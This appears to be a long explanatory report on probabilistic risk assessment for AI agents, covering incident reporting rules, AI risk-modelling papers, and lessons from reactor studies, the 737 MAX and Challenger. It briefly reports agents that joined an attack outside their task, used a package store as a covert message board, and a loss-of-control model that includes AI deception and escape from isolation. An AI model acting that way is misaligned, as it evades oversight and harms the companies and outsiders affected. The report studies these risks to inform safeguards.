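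Companies also need to review at least a sample of blocked actions before counting them as near misses. Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, told Anthropic that about 10% of its sessions include a block. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. At that rate, 9.5% of sessions with 25 checked actions (an illustrative number) would include at least one false alarm. Nearly all of Gusto's blocks could therefore be false alarms.

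### Incident reporting in late 2026

Companies have few legal duties to report agent incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, writing in May 2026, the EU's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. The reports go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them. California's law covers only a handful of leading developers and the gravest events, including loss of control, and doesn't require public disclosure. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027. No other jurisdiction had an AI-specific reporting requirement at the time.

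Most public knowledge therefore depends on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI keeps a public page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, on incidents that affected outsiders. On September 16 it disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI also plans to send the most serious alerts to staff around the clock, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under that rule, the staff on call on June 27 would probably have had to stop the run.

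According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log agent incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including the agents' apparent motives. Such investigations still depend heavily on the company. In METR's work at OpenAI, the company agreed to the questions and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that not wanting to discourage other companies affected some of its editing. Reactor owners have less control because they must report certain events, which NRC analysts then score.

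In September 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief about the Hugging Face incident. According to the page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but doesn't recommend any. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel member Qinghua Lu cited incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards as methods to build on, but warned that they may not be enough for more capable agents. Bouke describes the panel as calling for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine, which overstates its position.

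The panel's best argument for shared reporting is that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. Reactor operators had the same problem with losses of outside power, and pooled their records. Pooling records of agent incidents would be harder, because companies would first have to agree on what counts as an opportunity and an attempt.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treats the incident mainly as a failure of the models, when they see it as a failure of corporate oversight. The missed warnings and disabled safeguards support their point about oversight, and the panel also acknowledges in its press release that OpenAI overlooked basic security practices. But hundreds of agents also chose to join an attack that they recognized as outside their task. A reporting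 system therefore needs to record both the agents' behavior and the company's mistakes to provide data for the whole event tree.

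## What have attempts to apply probabilistic risk assessment to AI produced?

Since 2025, several groups have tried to adapt PRA to AI. Most study harm to whole societies or crimes that people commit with AI's help, which are much broader subjects than one company's agents. They also have far less operating data than reactor analysts do, so their main difficulty is estimating the probability of each branch.

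### Risk in bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from "aspects" of an AI system because an AI model has no parts comparable to a reactor's pumps and valves, which have known failure rates. These aspects include what the system can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. The assessor considers what harm each aspect could cause, alone or together with others.

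The assessor then works forwards from aspect to harm, much as in an event tree, and backwards from a harm to whatever would make it possible, much as in a fault tree.

Wisakanto and colleagues give likelihood and severity in bands, which are typically a factor of ten wide, because they think the evidence can't support anything more precise. They suggest estimating likelihood with three factors:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability) × P(harm | misuse)

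Suppose the capability certainly exists, the chance of misuse is between 1% and 10%, and the chance of harm after misuse is also between 1% and 10%. The chance of both misuse and harm is then between 0.01% and 1%. A single figure such as 0.1% would hide that hundredfold range.

The output is a report card that combines the estimates for all the risks assessed, along with a record of the assumptions behind them. The record may be the most useful part, because a critic can challenge one assumption without rejecting the whole assessment. But the three factors are too coarse for designing an agent's barriers. Guardrails, human review and recovery would all fall under the last factor, so the formula can't show which to improve. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that going through every aspect also produces many scenarios, possibly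 more than an assessor can handle.

### Following a ransomware gang

Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research organization SaferAI, chose fewer scenarios and more detailed numbers. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent a type of risk, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
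4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as scores on a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how much each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

The risk is the frequency of attempts multiplied by the probability that every step of the attack succeeds and by the harm. This is a single path through an event tree, where each step the attacker completes is a barrier that failed.

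SaferAI's team used the method to build nine models of cyberattacks, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe. In one of them, gangs of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through unpatched software, steal data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The estimates without AI are:

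| Factor | Best estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 10 | 1–40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75–500 |
| Gets into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Runs its own code there | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gains administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Finds the important systems | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreads to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collects valuable data | 90% | 75–95% |
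| Keeps control of its software | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copies the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypts the originals | 80% | 60–90% |
| Victim pays | 30% | 15–50% |

Multiplying the nine probabilities from entry to encryption gives 6.4%. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would therefore complete about 128 attacks a year, and about 38 victims would pay. The last step is to multiply the number of attacks by the damage per attack in dollars.

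All of these inputs are indirect estimates. To get ten gangs, for example, the team started from a rough total of 700 criminal groups and individuals who rent ransomware, then narrowed it down with a series of fractions, some from industry surveys and some assumed. The 200 attempts a year is a compromise between three calculations, which gave 150, 350 and 400. The 150 was supposed to be the most that a gang of ten could manage, so the team's best estimate is higher than its own upper limit.

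The low estimates for the number of gangs and the attempts each makes give 75 attempts a year, and the high estimates give 20,000. Murray and colleagues therefore fit a distribution to each estimate and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor and multiplies the values to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on this scenario. Each gave 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of benchmark difficulty. Small changes compound across the steps of an attack. If AI made each of the nine steps 10% more likely to succeed, the chance of completing an attack would rise from 6.4% to 15%.

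The experts' work was too slow and expensive to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the team asked a language model to play five experts. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI adds to the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

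In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated risk was higher with the best AI available in late 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. One reason is that the simulated experts thought AI might mislead skilled attackers. Another is that the team summarizes each quantity by its mean, which a long upper tail raises. For example, a baseline best guess of 10 gangs, with hard limits of 1 and 40, has a mean of (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6, or 13.5, under the distribution the team uses for quantities. If an estimator then raises the best guess to 11 but narrows the limits to 8 and 14, the mean falls to 11, so the estimated risk drops even though the best guess is higher.

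The models omit guardrails because Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can get full use of the AI. The models also leave out most of what defenders might do in response. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but consider them useful for setting priorities. Publishing the numbers also lets experts identify which estimates they disagree about.

### A bowtie for loss of control

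An analysis posted in June 2026 tried to estimate the probability that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It used a bowtie diagram, with one event in the middle, a fault tree on the left showing the event's causes, and an event tree on the right showing its consequences. Both sides include barriers.

The left side has six causes, including deception by an AI and malicious misuse. Each has a starting probability and two or three barriers. Deception, for example, starts at 20%, and its three barriers fail 60%, 50% and 45% of the time, so its result is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45, or 2.7%. Adding the results for all six causes gives 12.4%. The simulation, which also allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, gave a median of 12.8% and a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%.

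The analysts took the inputs from surveys, reports and essays about AI risk, and did not test any barriers. They acknowledge in their notes that they inferred several failure probabilities that no source gives. For instance, they based the 60% failure rate for keeping an AI in an isolated environment partly on informal role-playing games in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to release it. Such games are very weak evidence of how often modern network isolation fails.

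The narrow range is also misleading because the simulation drew each input independently, so high values for some inputs mostly cancelled low values for others. But experts who are too optimistic about one barrier may well be too optimistic about the rest. Setting every input to the low or high end of its stated range gives results from 4% to 30%. SaferAI's simulation handles this better because each run takes all its values from the same expert, which preserves that expert's optimism or pessimism across inputs.

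The analysts also assumed that the barriers fail independently. If failures of the barriers against each cause overlapped as much as their individual failure rates allow, the 12.4% would rise to 38%.

On the right side, the analysis reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if control is lost, and concludes that mitigation would usually work. But its formula already multiplies the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the central inputs give a score of about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the formula adds up six consequences. The low score is therefore not evidence that the barriers on the right side work.

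The analysts were reassured that their result of 12.8% agrees with expert surveys. But they had used some of the same surveys as inputs, so the figure mostly reflects what those experts already believed.

Expert estimates are more reliable when they can be checked against data. SaferAI's experts started from a baseline that drew on police and industry records, and future attacks can show whether their estimates were too high. Nobody has a comparable record for loss of control. The bowtie's most useful result is probably its sensitivity analysis. The total depended most on the starting probabilities of the six causes, which were also among the least certain inputs. Changing them moved the total between 8.2% and 17.9%, far more than changing any group of barriers did.

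### Disagreement over how to build the models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed unresolved questions in the field. Researchers have not agreed on the basic structure of a risk model, with candidates including event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks. If two groups model the same risk with different structures, their results are difficult to compare.

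Dependence between parameters is another unsolved problem. Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Accounting for dependence means considering every pair of parameters. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Few experts could give 45 reliable correlations, and rough guesses might add more uncertainty than they remove, which is a practical reason to keep models small.

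A small model, however, covers fewer of the ways that harm could occur. Participants suggested that many current estimates are best read as lower bounds, since they add up only the scenarios that someone chose to model. A lower bound can help a company decide which barrier to improve first, but it can't show that a system is safe enough. (Whether analysts could ever list all the failure modes is a question for a later section.)

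No one can yet check the totals against outcomes, because the catastrophes haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues recommend testing parts of a risk model instead, for example by measuring how much an AI helps novice hackers with one step of an attack. They also favor building several models of the same risk. Two models might disagree about the yearly damage but still rank the same safeguard first, and a decision-maker may need only that ranking.

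### Bayesian networks compared with event trees

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to judge when an AI system's cyber risk has become intolerable. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity influences another. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values its direct causes can take.

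The main advantage over an event tree is that a shared cause appears only once, linked to every barrier it affects. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the agents' attempts to delete a company's data follow a vague request from the user. The guardrail misses 30% of those attempts and 5% of the others, while reviewers miss 97% and 82% respectively. The average miss rates are still 10% and 85%, as in the worked example, but 9.1% of attempts now get past both barriers instead of 8.5%.

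Investigators can also use the network to infer likely causes from outcomes. If an attempt gets past both barriers, the probability that it followed a vague request rises from 20% to 64%, so an investigator would know to check for that first. New evidence about one node updates the probabilities of the others in the same way.

An event tree can hold the same information if the analyst splits the attempts into vague and clear ones. But the number of groups grows quickly, as it does with types of opportunity. Networks have a similar problem when many causes affect one node. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities.

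Event trees show the order in which barriers act and the outcome of each path more clearly than networks do, and their arithmetic is easier to check. A tree is therefore an easier starting point for a company with a handful of barriers. A network is worth the extra work once several barriers share causes of failure.

Retries are awkward in both diagrams. A standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so the analyst has to add separate nodes for each attempt.

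Using a Bayesian network doesn't guarantee these benefits. SaferAI's cyber models are formally Bayesian networks, but each step depends only on the step before it and on a benchmark score. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they can use this structure to calculate the probability of a complete attack, but not to answer other questions, such as how likely one step is to succeed if another does.

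Networks also need data as much as trees do. Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest starting with an expert's estimate and using Bayesian updating to revise it, much as reactor analysts update an industry average. But reactor analysts have results from routine generator tests, while data on AI-enabled attacks are sparse and sometimes come from security companies with a commercial reason to exaggerate the threat.

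### What regulators ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to model systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced models. It calls for "state of the art" methods but, according to Jackson and colleagues, doesn't define them. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, such as an event that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must publish their assessments, but the law also leaves the method largely to them.

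Aviation regulators can set numerical limits because manufacturers have accepted ways to argue that a design meets them. AI regulators have no method with a similar track record to prescribe, and the experts at the workshop couldn't agree on one. A legal requirement for event trees would also produce numbers of very uneven quality, as the bowtie analysis shows.

How much risk society should accept is a separate, political question. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

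Touzet and colleagues also looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements. The FAA, for example, bans aircraft designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe. A similar rule for agents might be that no agent's account can delete both a database and its backups, which an inspector could check without knowing any probabilities.

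### Little on ordinary agents

These efforts provide little information about how often deployed agents will cause incidents in everyday work. SaferAI's models begin with a criminal who intends to do harm, and the bowtie ends in outcomes such as infrastructure collapse. The workshop paper covers catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control. None of them supplies the inputs a company needs for an event tree of its own agents.

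A company that forecasts incidents involving its own AI agents can compare the forecast with what happens over the next year, which gives it an advantage over researchers who model catastrophes. But each company has to use its own logs to find how often its agents have an opportunity to cause an incident, and hardly any company has published that figure.

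## How well have risk numbers from nuclear power and aviation held up?

Engineers have published accident estimates for reactors and aircraft for half a century, long enough to compare some of them with what happened. Analysts have generally been better at finding a system's worst weaknesses than at estimating its total risk, and they have often overstated the precision of their estimates.

### The *Reactor Safety Study* and Three Mile Island

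In 1975 Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The NRC said in its press release that a person living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

Complaints from Congress, especially about the study's executive summary, led the NRC to appoint a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its stated margin of error was far too small.

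Rasmussen's team had little data on many failures and could not properly quantify common-cause failures, which may have made the study's risk estimate too low. But the team also used cautious regulatory assumptions and gave operators no credit for improvising, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Both choices raised the estimate. Lewis stressed in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his group was criticizing the stated uncertainty and had no reason to think the risk estimate was too high or too low.

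One member, Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted that analysts could ever use the method to show, with high confidence, that the rate of core melts was well below the limit set by experience. At the time, American water-cooled reactors had run for a few hundred reactor-years without a core melt, which showed only that the rate was probably below about one in 100 per reactor-year. The much lower figure of one in 20,000 depended on the model.

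The engineering firm Science Applications replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's estimate was most likely 12 times too high. It also found the study's error range too narrow by a factor of 13, so it agreed with Lewis about the uncertainty. In 1982 the same firm concluded that the study's estimates were too low, and an industry institute called the firm's new figures 30 times too high. Disagreements this large are good evidence that the original margin of error was too small.

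On January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable. It still supported wider use of PRA. Staff could use the study's numbers to compare designs if they took the criticisms into account, but they could not base any regulatory decision mainly on the numbers.

Ten weeks later, on March 28, a disturbance stopped the normal flow of water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. Operators misunderstood the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

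Rasmussen's team had warned about each of these elements. It found that disturbances to normal operation, small leaks and human error all contributed heavily to the risk, while regulators were concentrating on the sudden break of a large pipe. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect those findings.

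The accident is much weaker evidence about the estimate of one in 20,000. If American reactors had run for 500 reactor-years by then (a round number for illustration), the chance of a core melt at that rate would have been 2.5%. An accident so early suggests that the estimate was too low, but we can't tell from one event by how much.

### Predicted and observed core damage

Later estimates were similar or lower. A 2003 study for the European Commission gave one core-damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years as a common result. In 2008 the Electric Power Research Institute, which American utilities fund, put the average for US reactors at one in 50,000.

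In April 2011, a month after the Fukushima accident, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, compared such figures with the worldwide record. He counted about 14,400 reactor-years and 11 power reactors with serious core damage, or one per 1,309 reactor-years. In five of the 11, the damage was light enough for the owners to repair and restart the reactor.

A little over 400 reactors have been running since then, which brought the total to roughly 21,000 reactor-years by late 2026. The table assumes no further core damage. Its first two rows cover only the best-known accidents, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima (where three reactors melted down).

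| Accidents included | Fukushima counted as | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three best-known | One event | 3 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Three best-known | Three reactors | 5 | 1 in 4,200 |
| Cochran's list | One event | 9 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Cochran's list | Three reactors | 11 | 1 in 1,900 |

At a rate of one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the world should have had about one accident by now. The chance of three or more independent events would be about 9%, so the shortest list doesn't rule out that rate. At one per 50,000 reactor-years, the chance would be about 1%. Cochran's longer list is very hard to reconcile with either rate.

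People disagree about whether this is a fair test. PRA estimates apply to particular plants, while the worldwide record combines very different ones. Chernobyl was a Soviet design with little in common with the American reactors that Rasmussen's team studied. Owners also changed their plants after each accident, so the older entries describe reactors that no longer exist in that form. On this view, the record can't refute an estimate for a modern plant, just as the crash rate of all cars can't refute an estimate for one model.

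This defence is weak because it removes accidents from the record after they happen. Before 2011, few analysts would have set aside the General Electric reactors at Fukushima as untypical. In 1995 Sandia National Laboratories reported estimates for American reactors of the same types, ranging from one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 10 million. The assessments behind those estimates concentrated on accidents that start inside the plant. An earthquake and a tsunami more than 15 meters high caused the Fukushima accident, and the site's original design had allowed for a tsunami of about three meters.

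Assessing each reactor separately also misses the chance that several will fail together. If three reactors each had an independent one in 20,000 chance of core damage in a given year, all three would be damaged in the same year about once in eight trillion years. The tsunami damaged all three because they shared a site.

The worldwide count is therefore a poor test of any one plant's estimate, but a reasonable test of how much analysts tend to leave out. So a published total is probably best treated as a lower bound unless the analysts show that they covered external hazards and failures shared between reactors.

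### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

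Boeing's engineers classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic" in the FAA's guidance, so the stricter rules for catastrophic failures did not apply. Those rules include a ban on any single fault that could cause a catastrophic failure.

The lower classification depended on pilots reacting quickly. Under FAA guidance, a pilot should recognize and respond to this kind of emergency within four seconds, and Boeing's hazard assessments stated that a delay of more than ten seconds could be catastrophic. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* identifies at least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 that mention the test. Boeing found no record of telling the FAA about it.

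Boeing's December 2018 presentation to the FAA about its certification work revealed other gaps. Engineers had identified the danger of a false sensor reading but used their judgment to leave it out of the failure analysis. They had not repeated that analysis after changing MCAS during flight tests, and they had assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one. Boeing concluded that none of this broke the rules, and an FAA review, still in draft when the second airplane crashed, also found no violations.

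#### The estimate after the first crash

The FAA has a method for deciding what to do about faults in airplanes already in service, called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) gives its general formula:

fleet risk = expected occurrences × P(unsafe outcome | occurrence) × severity

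The first term is the expected number of times the fault will occur during the fleet's remaining life. The second is the chance that an occurrence leads to an accident. For a calculation covering the fleet's whole life, severity is deaths divided by people exposed. The formula is an event tree with all the barriers combined into one branch.

On December 3, 2018, FAA engineers applied TARAM to MCAS, assuming a future fleet of 4,800 airplanes and a 30-year life. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported that they also assumed 99 crews in 100 would follow the FAA's emergency instructions and react within ten seconds. They assumed a crash would kill everyone aboard, plus five bystanders for every 100 people on the airplane. The engineers projected that, without a software fix, there would be more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths.

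If the 1% was the only probability in the second term, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 occurrences over the life of the fleet. Each additional percentage point of crews who failed would then add 15 crashes.

Little evidence supported the FAA's assumption that 1% of flights with the fault would crash. The Lion Air airplane had suffered the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew had recovered, so by December one of the two known flights with the fault had crashed. Even with so small a sample, the 95% range for the crash rate is 1.3% to 98.7%, which is entirely above 1%. The FAA could argue that crews would do better after its instructions of November 7, although these never mentioned MCAS. The sample might also have been biased, because other crews could have handled the fault without anyone recording it. The Ethiopian crash came four months after the instructions and brought the total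 to two crashes in three known flights, which gives a range of 9% to 99%.

The timing of the second crash also suggests that the estimate was too low. Spread evenly over 4,800 airplanes flying for 30 years, 15 crashes amount to one per 9,600 airplane-years. Roughly 340 airplanes were flying between December 3 and March 10, or about 90 airplane-years in total. The FAA's estimate therefore implied about a 1% chance of a crash in those 14 weeks.

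#### What the FAA decided

The FAA let the airplane keep flying. Its review board considered the emergency instructions sufficient until Boeing could change the software, which the FAA expected by July 2019. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own TARAM analysis agreed with the FAA's conclusions. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more airplanes between the two crashes. The FAA grounded the fleet on March 13, 2019, a day after completing another TARAM analysis.

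FAA Administrator Steve Dickson later said that the December analysis had helped the agency decide how quickly to require a fix. Fifteen crashes were unacceptable, so a redesign was necessary whether the true figure was 15 or 150, but the difference mattered for whether the airplane could safely fly for another eight months. With about 400 airplanes flying over that period, the FAA's figures imply about 0.03 crashes. If one crew in ten failed, the figure would be 0.3, which few regulators would accept.

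The number also may not have reached everyone who needed it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House Transportation Committee that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis. The FAA declined to tell the committee which senior officials had known about it.

Congress ordered the review by the National Academies after the crashes. The reviewers considered it reasonable to multiply a chain of probabilities, but found that TARAM had no proper way to assess crews' reliability and gave analysts no guidance on uncertainty. They also learned that the FAA had only one recognized expert on the method. Their 13 recommendations include the following:

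- collect data on how flight, cabin and maintenance crews perform in a wide range of situations
- evaluate numerical methods for common-cause failures, which the FAA had been judging informally
- quantify uncertainty where practical, and document how decision-makers should account for it
- study whether independent experts could review major analyses and the decisions based on them
- rank the contributors to risk, so that the FAA can compare possible fixes

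Using a range instead of a single figure addresses the 737 MAX error most directly. A range of 1% to 50% for crew failure would have changed the estimate from 15 crashes to between 15 and 750, and the board would have seen that its interim decision depended almost entirely on pilots.

### When separate teams estimate the same risk

Accidents are too rare to test most estimates, but several teams can assess the same plant to see whether their results agree. In the European ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, seven teams of specialists analyzed an ammonia storage site. They shared the same documents, a site visit and the answers to one another's questions. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*.

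Six teams estimated frequencies. The table gives four of the eight accidents that all six covered, with ranks worked out from the teams' estimates:

| Accident | Lowest estimate per year | Highest estimate per year | Highest ÷ lowest | Rank among the eight (1 = most likely) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain 4-inch pipe breaks | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 12 | 1st to 3rd |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 170 | 1,400 | 1st to 6th |
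| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 270 | 25,000 | 1st to 6th |
| Truck's tank bursts | 1 in 670 million | 1 in 4.3 million | 150 | 8th for every team |

Every team ranked the pipe near the top and the truck's tank at the bottom, but the teams disagreed widely about the two unloading arms. Although Lauridsen and colleagues emphasize the teams' good agreement on ranking, a manager with money to fix one problem could have received different advice from different teams.

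Many of the differences came from ordinary choices. Teams assumed different lengths of pipe, and some ignored that certain pipes were in use for only part of the year. They took failure rates from different databases, or different rates from the same database. They also disagreed about which causes of failure to include.

The estimates of harm also varied. If a ship's tank ruptured, estimates of how far away the ammonia could kill people ranged from 65 meters to 10 kilometers. Five teams mapped the area where a permanent resident would face at least a one in 100,000 risk of death each year, and its average radius ranged from 125 to 1,310 meters. A town planner who used one team's map could approve houses on land that another team considered too dangerous.

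The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident required instead of estimating probabilities. It ranked a burst in the truck's tank among the most likely accidents, while all the other teams ranked it last. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that counting barriers ignores how strong each one is. A company that counts the safeguards around an AI agent without measuring their miss rates could make the same mistake.

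Lauridsen and colleagues also cite an earlier European exercise in which individual teams' error ranges were much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. A team's error range usually covers uncertainty in its data, but not the chance that another competent team would build a different model. Lewis's group had also found that the error ranges in the *Reactor Safety Study* were too narrow.

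Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The program ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights was about 39% under the engineers' estimate and about one in a million under the managers'. The managers' figure did not come from an event tree, so it shows the danger of unsupported confidence more than a fault in PRA.

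### Informing a decision or dictating it

In *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004), the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis gave a widely cited defence of PRA. He argued that many critics attack risk-based decisions, which follow directly from the number, such as licensing any plant whose estimated risk is below a limit. Regulators, he said, instead make risk-informed decisions, in which they consider the number alongside traditional safety requirements such as backup systems and safety margins. He wanted PRA to reveal weaknesses that traditional methods miss, and he considered independent review of each assessment essential.

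Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, compares PRA with the usual alternative, expert opinion expressed in words. She argues that experts who call two risks "small" give a manager no way to compare them, and that they generally overlook how one failure makes another more likely. She also wants analysts to keep their own preferences out of the estimate, so that the person responsible can decide how much risk to accept.

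American nuclear plants provide some evidence that this approach works. The *Reactor Safety Study* and later assessments showed that a station blackout could contribute heavily to the risk of a core melt, and in 1988 the NRC required every plant to be able to cope with one for a set time. Plant owners then assessed their own reactors, and many changed equipment or procedures as a result. The industry's average estimate of one core-damage accident in 50,000 reactor-years is lower than Rasmussen's one in 20,000, but comparing two estimates can't prove that plants became safer. The fall in recorded common-cause failures since the late 1990s is better evidence because it comes from counts rather than estimates. But plants also improved their training and maintenance after Three Mile Island, so PRA accounts for only part of the improvement.

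A risk-informed decision can still be a bad one. According to the National Academies, the FAA never intended TARAM to be the only basis for deciding whether an airplane was unsafe, and the method has no numerical threshold for grounding a fleet. The FAA's December 2018 decision was therefore risk-informed in form, but it failed because officials relied on an untested assumption about pilots. A fixed rule that no single sensor failure may cause a crash would have protected passengers better.

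Overall, the record supports risk comparisons more than absolute figures. If an analyst uses failure rates that are all ten times too low, the total will be wrong, but the ranking of single failures will not change. When an analyst compares two designs, the factors common to both designs also cancel out.

A comparison of two risks fails when an error affects only one of them. Rasmussen's team considered the risk from tsunamis negligible because it assumed that designers would allow for the largest expected waves. A manager who relied on such a ranking would have spent nothing on a higher sea wall. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues objected to the study's similar conclusions about fires and earthquakes. A low rank is trustworthy only if the analysts studied that hazard as carefully as the ones ranked above it.

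Absolute figures are most reliable for events that analysts can count, such as losses of outside power. For rarer outcomes, a total can still settle a decision if every value within a realistic error range would lead to the same choice, as with the decision to redesign MCAS. It can't justify keeping a system in service if that justification depends on a probability nobody has measured.

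## Does a chain of events leave out the causes that matter most?

An event tree can understate the risk even when the probability on every branch is accurate, because the analyst may have left out some paths. Some critics also argue that certain accidents don't follow a chain of failures. Both objections apply to reactors and aircraft, but they are more serious for AI agents.

### Paths nobody thought of

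Kaplan and Garrick's extra entry for whatever the analyst has missed needs a probability, but nobody can count events that nobody has thought of.

Reactor analysts at least have a fixed set of parts to examine, whereas an agent with command-line access can do nearly anything its permissions allow, in any order. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an AI system can also create failure paths that no event diagram contains. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, for instance, agents used a software package store as a message board, which few analysts would have included in an event tree.

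A tree for an agent also goes out of date quickly. Developers replace models every few months, and a new model may find a route that the old one never tried.

Working backwards from the harm avoids part of the problem. An agent might delete a database for many reasons, but every path to the deletion requires an account with permission to do it. Removing that permission from the agent's account blocks even the paths that nobody has listed, unless the agent can find the password to another account that has it.

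In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) go further and recommend building each agent for a single task. They argue that a general-purpose agent's scope is too wide for anyone to write precise safety requirements. A company that follows this advice gives up some of the flexibility that makes agents useful.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

An analysis that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a million really gives the probability if its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

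P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the calculated risk is one in a million, the chance that the analysis is flawed is 1%, and the risk if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The total risk is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 1.1 in 100,000. This total is about 11 times the calculated risk, and 91% of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is flawed.

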